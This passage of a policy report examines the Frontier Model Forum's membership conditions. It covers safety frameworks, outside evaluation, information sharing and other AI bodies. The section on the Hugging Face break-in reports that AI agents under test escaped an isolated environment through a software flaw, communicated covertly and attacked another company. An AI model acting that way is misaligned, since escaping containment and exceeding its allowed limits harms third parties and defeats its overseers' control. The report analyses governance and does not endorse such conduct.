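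Anthropic made the clearest change in February 2026, when it removed from its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, its commitments to pause regardless of what other companies did. It argued mainly that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The previous version had already let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor had passed the same danger level without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk.

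OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, which allows it to adjust its own safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would not do this lightly and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025).

Google DeepMind revised its framework so that release decisions can consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. It also replaced a promise that its safety arguments "will be updated" with a statement that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". The framework describes a balance between safety and innovation, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

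The evidence on Meta is weaker. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that wording, a dangerous ability already available elsewhere might not count. SaferAI compared successive versions only for Google DeepMind and xAI, so we cannot confirm from its study that Meta's promise used to be stronger.

The companies' shared reason has merit, because a pause by one laboratory does little good if an equally capable model comes out elsewhere a month later, and a laboratory that falls behind loses influence over how the rest of the industry behaves. But each company now measures itself against the others. If one lowers its standards, the rest have a reason to lower theirs, so standards can fall without any company deciding that the resulting level of risk is acceptable.

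A consortium could help because its members could all accept the same rule on when to stop. In *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed similar shared standards, under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each agreed level of capability. The Forum's conditions include no such rule. In a 2025 publication, it warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. A common rule for the Forum's six members would only partly address that worry, since Moonshot and others outside the Forum are only months behind.

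None of the revisions would disqualify a company under the Forum's published conditions, because a framework that lets the company's leaders decide whether to pause still describes a process that "may lead to" delay. The promises also don't predict conduct very well. OpenAI loosened its text in 2025 but stopped training in 2026. Anthropic, with the highest-scoring framework, dropped its strongest pause commitments and then decided it didn't need to pause.

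### Support for outside evaluation

The Forum's research test requires evidence that a company supports third-party evaluations, in which outsiders test its models or safety work. It doesn't specify who chooses the evaluator, what the evaluator may see or whether the company can block publication. These terms largely determine how hard the test is to pass, because a careless company can invite evaluators without risking bad publicity if it controls what they publish.

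In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous capabilities and the risks of losing control of AI systems, ran a pilot study of AI agents used inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. All four are listed as Forum members, and each could cite the study as evidence of support.

METR's work at Anthropic during the rest of the year shows how much the terms can vary. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it worked unpaid, had ten business days of access to the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

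In October METR published a more thorough review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It assessed Anthropic's argument in the *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The argument rested on eight claims, including that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably prevent the worst harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July.

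But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

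Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review. Allowing such criticism to be published is good evidence that a company supports outside evaluation. Giving up the veto beforehand would have been better evidence, because the public cannot know how many reviews a company has suppressed. All twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study scored 0% on promising to let evaluators publish without interference.

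Anthropic soon went beyond its framework. On 15 October it announced that it would give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team has, and would have no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The October review had taken place under the older terms.

The first results under the closer arrangement came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic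 had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

It is reasonable for a company to want this, but it makes applicants harder for the Forum to assess. Several companies on the Forum's board are the competitors Anthropic was worried about, and an applicant would hesitate to show them its most revealing safety evidence for the same reason. The Forum may therefore have to judge applicants on weaker evidence than an independent evaluator could see, unless it asks an evaluator to examine the evidence and report only a conclusion.

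OpenAI's relationship with METR became part of a dispute that October. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

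The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company can sincerely support outside evaluation and still punish staff who pass on secrets, but it can also use secrecy rules to keep bad news from evaluators. Either way, evaluators learn much less if employees are afraid to talk to them, and the Forum's test does not mention employees. Before the dismissals, SaferAI gave OpenAI's framework 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because OpenAI referred to a whistleblower policy without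 promising not to retaliate. Anthropic and G42 scored 90%.

OpenAI has since expanded outside access. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its safety work from inside the company. The protocols include sections on discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The invitation counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, because a company hostile to METR would be unlikely to invite it in. But it came five weeks after the dismissals, when OpenAI had a reputation to repair, so it is weak evidence about why the three lost their jobs.

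### Keeping the commitment after joining

The companies concerned had joined the Forum before the events of 2026, so only a continuing condition could have applied to those events. Such a condition works only if somebody checks from time to time that members still meet it.

A demanding safety test that keeps careless firms out when repeated every year can fail if firms take it only at entry, because a careless firm can behave well for long enough to get in. Suppose, for illustration, that membership is worth 10 a year for three years, and that each test costs a careful firm 4 and a careless firm 14 to pass. If the consortium tests firms only at entry, the careless firm spends 14 to gain 30, so it joins. If the consortium tests them every year, the careless firm would have to spend 42 for the same 30, so it stays out, while the careful firm spends 12 and still comes out 18 ahead.

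The Forum's wording doesn't make clear whether a firm must meet the safety requirements once or keep meeting them. Each requirement begins with "Member firms must", which could mean that the firm must keep meeting it. But most of the safety requirements are to "provide evidence", which a firm could do once, in its application.

The Frontier Model Forum has published no procedure for rechecking or removing members, and its news list up to February 2026 mentions no review or removal. If the unpublished bylaws contain such a procedure, it might worry a member that broke its commitments, but the public couldn't tell whether the Forum was applying it.

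Even a mild continuing condition would have had some effect on the events of 2025 and 2026. For instance, the Forum could require members to publish their reasons whenever they weaken a safety framework. Anthropic would have met this condition when it dropped its pause commitments. Google DeepMind would have had to explain its revisions, if SaferAI's reading of them is right.

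## Taking part in joint work as a condition

The Frontier Model Forum's third condition requires members to commit to taking part in workshops and activities, and to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The Forum can check this more easily than anything in the safety condition, because it can see whether a company has paid and attended. But by Spence's reasoning, the condition can't separate careful firms from careless ones, because there is no reason to think careless firms find the fee harder to pay.

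The Frontier Model Forum's membership page lists no minimum number of workshops and doesn't specify which staff must attend, so a company could send the people who test its models or those who handle its public affairs. Four of the six directors named in the Forum's December 2025 annual report held posts in policy or public affairs, though technical staff take part in other work. The condition doesn't require members to share information, follow the Forum's published advice or disclose whether they have followed it.

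The Forum's dues and revenue suggest that each member pays about $500,000 a year. The tax return that Siviq reproduces also shows that the Forum was owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024, a quarter of that year's dues. That could be one founder's whole fee, but it could also be half the fee from each of two founders.

The Forum spent $1.03 million that year, about half its income. A fifth of the spending went to lawyers. It spent only $3,953 on conferences and meetings, so members presumably met online or in one another's offices.

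If the three years run from the day a company joins, Amazon and Meta are committed until May 2027, so Meta is somewhat less likely to have left already. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, still listed Meta as one of six members in *The AI Security Landscape*, his June 2026 testimony to Congress.

### Workstreams and published briefs

Much of the joint work takes place in workstreams, which are standing groups that each cover one subject. The annual report lists four, on biological risks, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and companies' safety frameworks. By June 2026, the menu on the Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* page also listed one on nuclear risks.

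In the biology group, for example, specialists from the member companies meet regularly with outside experts, and the Forum turns their discussions into short papers called issue briefs. The first, in December 2024, sorted biological safety tests by method and subject so that companies could use the same terms. The next, in March 2025, divided test results into those fit for the public, those for trusted experts only and those a company should keep private. The advice on when biological knowledge calls for extra safeguards followed in May 2025. In the cyber group, experts also review all material before publication in case it would help attackers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page.

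By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Anyone can use them, but members have more influence over what they contain. For example, security experts from member companies helped write the jailbreak rating method released in November 2026. The method combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely that capability applies, and how easy the technique is to use and to discover. Outsiders can comment until 21 December, and the Forum will review their comments in consultation with its members. A company that expects regulators to borrow the Forum's definitions therefore has a reason to join before the Forum writes them.

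### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders also set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to pay for outside research. Its donors are the four founding companies, three philanthropic organisations (Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations) and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who helped create Skype.

The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. That leaves less than $3 million in the fund. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over the fund.

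One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with photographs and microscope images. It measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Its developers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, have made it available to safety teams, regulators and academics.

Giving to the fund is not a condition of membership, and a member can fulfil its financial commitment without doing so. The Forum's list of donors does not include Amazon or Meta. Half of the donors are not AI companies, and a firm that wanted to support safety research could have done so without joining.

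### The information-sharing agreement

Members receive more exclusive information under the agreement they signed in March 2025. Before that, the Forum shared information more informally, alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. It also spent about a year with members' experts and lawyers working out what competitors could safely tell one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information.

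| Category | What it covers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, acting autonomously |

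Only member firms may receive the information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, model testing and plans for responding to incidents. A member that heard about a jailbreak of a rival's model could check its own model for the same weakness but could not use that information to win the rival's customers. The Forum has not explained how it would detect or punish misuse.

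The agreement is voluntary. Meserole described it to Congress as a "side agreement" that all members are party to, and the Forum's membership page doesn't mention it. The agreement allows companies to share information but sets no public minimum, so a member could apparently meet the third condition without sharing any jailbreaks.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the information-sharing arrangement to develop guidance and test data for prompts about biology or hacking that could serve good or bad ends. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

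This would be an effect of membership, but the Forum gives no example of a flaw that a member fixed as a result, and it has an interest in reporting success. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how companies use the agreement are unclear. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. The Forum could still publish how many warnings members exchanged, how many companies sent them and how many of the warnings led to a fix.

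### Club goods and free riding

The economist James Buchanan explained why people pay for shared but exclusive benefits in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). Economists had mostly contrasted private goods, such as bread, with public goods, such as national defence, which people enjoy whether or not they pay. Buchanan studied the goods in between, such as a swimming pool whose members split the cost and fence everyone else out. Each new member lowers the others' share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded, so the club should grow until the saving from one more member no longer outweighs the extra crowding.

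If six Forum members split $3 million equally, each pays $500,000. A seventh member would reduce each share to about $429,000, and the saving of roughly $71,000 is trivial for Microsoft or Google. The members' decision on a new applicant is much more likely to depend on what the applicant knows and whether its presence would make them less frank.

The Forum's published briefs are a public good, so companies can free ride on them. Suppose there are ten AI companies and each $500,000 fee funds published work worth $200,000 to each company (only the fee is a real figure). Each fee then produces $2 million in benefits, so the industry is better off if every company pays. But a company gets back only $200,000 from its own fee, so it would be $300,000 better off staying out and reading the work the others fund.

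If each member also receives confidential warnings worth $400,000 a year to it, joining brings a company $600,000 in benefits for its $500,000 fee. The company gains $100,000, so it joins. The exclusive benefit only has to cover the $300,000 that the company would otherwise lose by joining, not the whole fee.

Members can free ride too, by reading others' warnings and sending none. Suppose reporting a jailbreak costs a company $50,000 in staff time and embarrassment, and saves each of the other five members $30,000. The group gains $100,000 overall, but the reporting company loses $50,000 unless the others report jailbreaks too. Six companies whose staff meet regularly can notice who never contributes, but that would be harder in a body with more than a hundred members.

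The Forum's history offers little evidence that exclusive information attracts members. Amazon and Meta joined ten months before the agreement existed, and no company is known to have joined since. Perhaps outsiders don't value the information enough to join, or the members haven't wanted to admit anyone.

The Forum now plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. This should make more models safer, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. Sharing with non-members would also weaken the reason to join. In the example, a company that could get the same warnings from outside would again lose $300,000 by joining. The Forum could limit this effect by asking non-members to send warnings in return. It may also care more about spreading the information than about collecting another fee.

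### Taking part without being careful

A firm can attend every workshop and pay every bill without changing how it trains or releases a model. A careful firm can also stay out of the consortium, read its briefs and do its own testing. G42, which is not a member, scored higher than four of the six members when SaferAI graded companies' safety frameworks.

Taking part could still make a company safer if its engineers learned of a weakness they would otherwise have missed. This depends on who attends and what they can change at their own company. The Forum chose a narrow scope for its agreement partly to bring together the teams that build the technical defences, which is more promising than bringing together public affairs staff. But an attendance record wouldn't show whether those teams acted on what they heard.

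### Sharing information about distillation

Companies have a strong commercial reason to share information about distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this legitimately, for instance to make a smaller version of their own model. The Forum calls it adversarial when someone does it covertly or against the original developer's terms.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter.

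*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a public brief from the Frontier Model Forum, makes the safety argument that a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, so it could help someone whom the original would refuse. Meserole told Congress that the danger grows when developers release such copies openly, because anyone can then use them. The argument is plausible, especially for skills such as hacking. But the original developer would want to stop cheap copies even if the model were harmless.

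Sharing information about suspicious accounts should make distillers easier to detect. Some distillers ask a model to write out its reasoning on difficult scientific problems, or to explain in detail how it would grade an answer. Students and researchers do the same for innocent reasons, so a single company may struggle to tell them apart from distillers. If several companies compare suspicious accounts, they may find the same customer collecting answers from all of them.

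It is less clear that the agreement covers all of this. Its "threats" category concerns unauthorised access, but a distiller may be a paying customer who breaks the terms of use. Even if the information qualifies, members may use it only for safety and security. Blocking a distiller's account protects both a company's safeguards and its sales, and outsiders can't tell which the company meant to protect. Meserole has asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust law.

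Members' work on distillation is therefore weak evidence that they are unusually committed to safety, since a company that cared only about profit would do it too. Their work on dangerous biology prompts is better evidence, because it protects the public and does little to keep competitors from catching up. Distillation also complicates admission, because if members suspected a Chinese applicant of copying their models, admitting it would mean showing it how they catch copiers.

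### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a member's models harmed a company outside the Forum. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion into part of its systems by autonomous AI agents, which reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which said in its technical report on the incident that it had been testing its models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve the test. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol.

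OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to researchers cited in CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). That month, agents inside OpenAI also began communicating with one another through Artifactory, a program for storing software packages. They later escaped through a previously unknown flaw in it.

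No public evidence shows that the Forum's sharing arrangement played any part before the break-in or in the response to it. OpenAI may have warned the other members privately, but under the published rules only members could receive information through the arrangement, and Hugging Face was not a member.

Membership would have helped Hugging Face only if OpenAI had understood the earlier signs and chosen to share them. It is unclear how much OpenAI understood in May. If it knew that its agents were probing Hugging Face, it could have contacted the company without a consortium. A voluntary agreement might not have persuaded it to be more open. The Forum warned in May that companies share less when they fear legal liability or losing a competitive advantage, and a company whose agents are attacking someone else has reason to fear both.

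The arrangement was designed for the regular exchange of safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's May brief distinguished this from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority, and incident response, in which it contains the damage. At a workshop that month, the Forum said it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting. Hugging Face needed a prompt warning and help with the response, and the Forum had not committed to providing either, even to its members.

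More information from other members would probably not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products, which it was not using in the tests, would have recognised the agents' activity as unsafe. The Forum had published a brief on securing AI agents on 3 June, only weeks before the attack. That left little time to rebuild a testing system, so the break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored the advice, but membership had not ensured that its tests were secure.

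Hugging Face might have gained more from contacts at other members during the attack. It first tried to defend itself with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safeguards blocked "a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). It then switched to an open model from Z.ai, which isn't a member either. A direct contact at Anthropic might have got the blocks lifted, though the Forum doesn't list this among its benefits.

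Hugging Face then published what it had learned about the attack, so the Forum's members could study it without giving anything in return. An open alliance formed after the break-in has given companies outside the Forum another place to work together.

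## How other AI bodies decide who may join

Most AI bodies are much easier to join than the Frontier Model Forum. An organisation can usually join by paying a fee or supporting the body's cause, and the published terms contain nothing like the Forum's requirement for evidence of safety reviews and research.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Members develop and share open-source tools for protecting software and AI agents. Nvidia's launch post, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, used the break-in to argue that defenders need models they can run on their own computers. Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions with Z.ai's open model.

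The Alliance grew from roughly two dozen founding members to more than 120 in a week, according to SiliconANGLE. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* gave a higher number for the launch. The roster in Nvidia's post had 122 names in late October, so growth had almost stopped after the first week. At least one earlier member, the investment company BlackRock, was missing from that roster. SiliconANGLE had listed it in August, and nobody has publicly explained its absence.

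In its post, Nvidia invites governments, companies and researchers to take part, and organisations can get in touch about joining. The post sets no condition on capability, safety or money. Somebody presumably reviews each request, but Nvidia didn't say who.

The membership is therefore very mixed. It includes DoorDash, Pinterest, and five of the six companies outside the Forum whose safety frameworks SaferAI graded (G42, xAI, Nvidia, Naver and Cohere). It also includes Mistral, which had no framework for SaferAI to grade. A customer can thus learn almost nothing about how careful a company is from seeing its name on the roster.

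Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not joined, although the members include Wiz, a security company Google agreed to buy in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he worried about people turning open-weight models into weapons and wanted mandatory safety tests for all models, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*.

The three companies don't seem to object to large groups as such. All of them helped start the Coalition for Secure AI, which lets any developer take part in its technical work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). But the Open Secure AI Alliance also takes a political position. In its launch post, Nvidia urged governments not to put blanket restrictions on open frontier models. A company that wants such restrictions, or that makes its money from closed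 models, has a reason to stay away even if the Alliance would admit it. The Alliance therefore has a selection effect even without admission conditions, because it attracts companies that favour open models.

Most of the Alliance's visible results so far are software contributed by members. Microsoft offered PyRIT, a program that helps testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, and Amazon offered Cedar, a language for writing rules about what a user or agent may do. Both companies had released these tools as open source well before the Alliance existed, so the contributions are weak evidence that joining changed what either company did. Nvidia, however, released new research software, a framework meant to make AI agents' behaviour easier to test and audit.

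The Linux Foundation took over governance of the Alliance from Nvidia on 2 September, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026). The foundation is a non-profit that looks after many open-source projects on which competing companies work together. Applicants may be more comfortable joining if a neutral body runs the Alliance, because Nvidia sells chips to many of the members and competes with others, such as Intel.

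### The Alliance's plan for sharing incidents

Members of the Alliance have proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which would collect reports of security incidents and near misses involving AI. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft to public comment on 4 August.

Under the proposal, an organisation would report an incident in confidence. The exchange would tell anyone affected, then work out which protections had failed. Reviewers would look beyond the model to the tools it used, the people supervising it and the outside companies involved. They might find that a cloud provider had left a test connected to the internet when the developer believed it was isolated. The exchange would then publish advice and reusable tests so that others could avoid the same failure.

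The draft's possible recommendations for agents that reach real systems by accident include blocking all internet traffic that nobody has specifically allowed, having an independent person check that a test is isolated, and stopping an agent automatically when the limits of its task are unclear. These suggestions closely fit that summer's incidents, which included the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had disclosed on 31 July that three of its models attacked real targets during tests because a configuration error left them connected to the internet.

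SAFE would fill one of the gaps in the Forum's information-sharing agreement, which does not cover outsiders such as Hugging Face. SAFE is meant to notify affected organisations, and its proposed members include hosting companies, AI customers, independent researchers and government bodies, according to THE Journal. But SAFE would still depend on companies reporting their own problems.

The Linux Foundation compares SAFE with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and other aviation staff send in confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before publishing the lessons. Reporting also benefits the staff, because the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, generally doesn't penalise someone for an accidental violation they reported to NASA within ten days. SAFE has no regulator behind it that could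 offer AI companies the same protection, and its designers say it must respect existing legal obligations, so a company that fears a lawsuit would still have a reason not to report.

Reports are also harder to keep confidential in a large group. If every participant could read every report, a company would reveal its weaknesses to dozens of competitors and possibly to an attacker. SAFE could avoid this by having a small independent staff read the original reports and share only the lessons. The draft calls for independent governance, with no single vendor controlling the findings. That would allow such an arrangement but doesn't guarantee it.

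SAFE was still a proposal in early September. Its most serious weakness may be that it seems best designed to study accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not belong to the Alliance.

### Joining by fee, cause or invitation

Several older bodies have published more detailed membership terms than the Alliance has. The oldest is the Partnership on AI, which technology companies, charities and universities formed in 2016 to promote responsible AI. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023, supports open-source AI. Members of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) write guidance and tools for protecting AI systems, and MLCommons members build benchmarks, including a safety benchmark called AILuminate.

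The table also includes the US government's AI Safety Institute Consortium. "Not stated" means the body's public terms for joining don't cover the point, though its bylaws or member agreements may.

| Body | Who is eligible | Safety condition | Cost | Who decides | Removal of members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Organisations that express interest | None stated | None stated | Not stated | Not stated |
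| Partnership on AI | Companies and other organisations | Members "endeavor to uphold" general principles | Annual contribution from companies, amount not stated | The board | Not stated |
| AI Alliance | Organisations that support open-source AI, by invitation | Support for safe and open innovation | Money, staff, software or computing power | Not stated | Can withdraw support from a member's project; expulsion not stated |
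| CoSAI | Organisations that pay dues | None stated | $1,300 to $70,000 a year | Not stated | Not stated |
| MLCommons | Any organisation or individual | None stated | Free to $90,000 a year, plus a joining fee for paying members | The board, for some free memberships | Not stated |
| AI Safety Institute Consortium | Organisations with relevant expertise, products, data or models | No safety record required | A contribution to the work | The US government | Not stated |

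The Partnership on AI comes closest to having a general safety condition. Its *Tenets*, as published on an older version of its website, commits members to trying to make AI research and technology robust and reliable and to keep it within secure limits. But the tenets provide no way to measure these efforts, and a company can sincerely claim to be trying however its models behave.

The Partnership's board must approve every application, and half of its directors must come from non-profit organisations, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Companies alone therefore can't vote an applicant in. At the Forum, by contrast, every director represents a member company. The Partnership also treats a company's annual payment as a charitable gift and gives the company nothing in exchange, to reduce donors' influence over its work. Partnership on AI has announced that its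 recent entrants include the law firm DLA Piper, the Open Library Foundation and MLCommons, which is also one of the bodies compared here.

The AI Alliance judges applicants mainly on what they can do for open-source AI. According to its *What are the criteria for an organization to be considered for membership?*, applicants should share the Alliance's mission, commit resources, diversify its membership and increase its influence. The wording was firmer in 2024, when the Alliance's *Open innovation in AI is essential* stated that members "must meet" criteria in these four categories. Attractive applicants now "generally meet" them.

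However, AI Alliance's *Join our community* says applications are "by invitation only", although the heading above this invites them. The related trade association is openly recruiting, with four levels of paid membership. Dues pay for lobbying and public campaigns for open-source AI. A company that only wants to support open-source AI politically may therefore find it easier to join than one that wants a role in the research.

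The main condition for joining CoSAI or MLCommons is paying a membership fee. Both charge large organisations more than small ones (CoSAI, *Join Us*; MLCommons, *Get Involved*). The next table shows what two imaginary companies would pay over three years, the minimum commitment at the Forum. The Forum's figure assumes that every member pays the estimated $500,000 a year. MLCommons' figures use its prices from before a planned rise in June 2025, so its current fees are probably higher.

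| Three years' membership | Company with 50 staff | Company with 5,000 staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoSAI, ordinary sponsor | $18,900 | $94,500 |
| MLCommons | $72,000 | $360,000 |
| Frontier Model Forum (estimate) | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

Much of the work at other AI bodies doesn't require membership. Anyone who signs a licence agreement can contribute to CoSAI's projects, according to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, while paying sponsors also get seats on the committees that run CoSAI. MLCommons lets outsiders join the group that develops its safety benchmark. A small company with one good safety engineer could take part in either for free, but would have no vote on what they publish.

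MLCommons can also admit companies that some members may not trust. It accepts any organisation on a "non-discriminatory basis" (*Our Members*), but limits those on the US Commerce Department's trade-restriction lists to its open projects. The department put Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, on one of these lists in January 2025, so Z.ai could join MLCommons but work only on the open projects. The Forum could use a similar arrangement to discuss biological risks with a Chinese laboratory without showing it how members detect people copying their models.

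How carefully a body chooses its members depends largely on what they share. Under its published governance rules, the AI Alliance bars participants from bringing confidential information into its projects, discussions or events, partly to avoid breaking competition law. This also limits what an untrustworthy member could leak. The Forum's members exchange working jailbreaks, so admitting an untrustworthy member could do them much more harm.

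The same AI Alliance rules contain the only penalty in the table. If a member runs a project with the AI Alliance's support and breaks its openness requirements, the AI Alliance can stop supporting the project. This is a continuing condition, but it concerns matters such as software licences and who may contribute. MLCommons also checks members every year, but only for how many people a company employs, which determines its fee.

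The AI Safety Institute Consortium started with more than 200 members in February 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that housed the institute, had invited letters of interest from any organisation with something useful to contribute. The agency chose the participants, so a company's competitors had no formal vote on its admission. Participants generally had to sign a research agreement with the agency.

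In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was still testing models in September 2026, but it is unclear whether the consortium still accepts members.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

None of these bodies can force a company to join or to follow its advice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI will have more power over developers. The idea dates from 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Hassabis wanted it to test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times reported that he expected the industry to provide most of its funding, because it would need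 expensive specialists and a lot of computing power.

The three companies were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for joint testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Their plan for a joint body with the government stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, 李 reports. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before it got more involved.

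Besides setting standards for testing, incident reports and auditors, the authority might test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some planners doubted that it had enough resources and wanted to add more tests. If both bodies tested models, they would have to agree on which result counted when their results differed.

By late September the planners were discussing who might lead the authority. 金融界 reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, about becoming chief executive. The planners also discussed Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, for senior posts. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was a possible scientific adviser. METR evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI, so if she took the post she might have to stay out of decisions about which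 evaluators to certify. The companies had not yet contacted some of the people under discussion.

The planners had not settled the membership rules either. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out of evaluation at first, but evaluation is separate from membership. The authority would set benchmarks to decide which models to evaluate. A company could vote on the standards before any of its models met those benchmarks, or could face evaluation under standards it had no part in writing. Some people in the industry worry about the second possibility, especially for developers of open models. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

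The two bodies might set different capability thresholds. Meta was capable enough to join the Forum in 2024, but the authority's first evaluations would probably not cover it. A high threshold makes sense if the authority has only enough staff to test a few models, but less so if a slightly weaker open model is more dangerous in practice because anyone can remove its safeguards.

### What FINRA has that the authority lacks

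The Securities Exchange Act makes FINRA membership a practical necessity for brokers and generally requires them to register with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The law also requires FINRA to have rules that admit any registered broker who meets its standards, so existing members can't turn away a qualified firm because it would be a strong competitor. A firm that FINRA refuses can appeal within the organisation and then to the SEC, which also has to approve most of FINRA's rules. The Forum has published no comparable protection for applicants.

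FINRA's requirements continue after a firm joins. Brokers must keep enough capital, supervise their staff and let FINRA inspect them. Those that break the rules can be fined, suspended or expelled.

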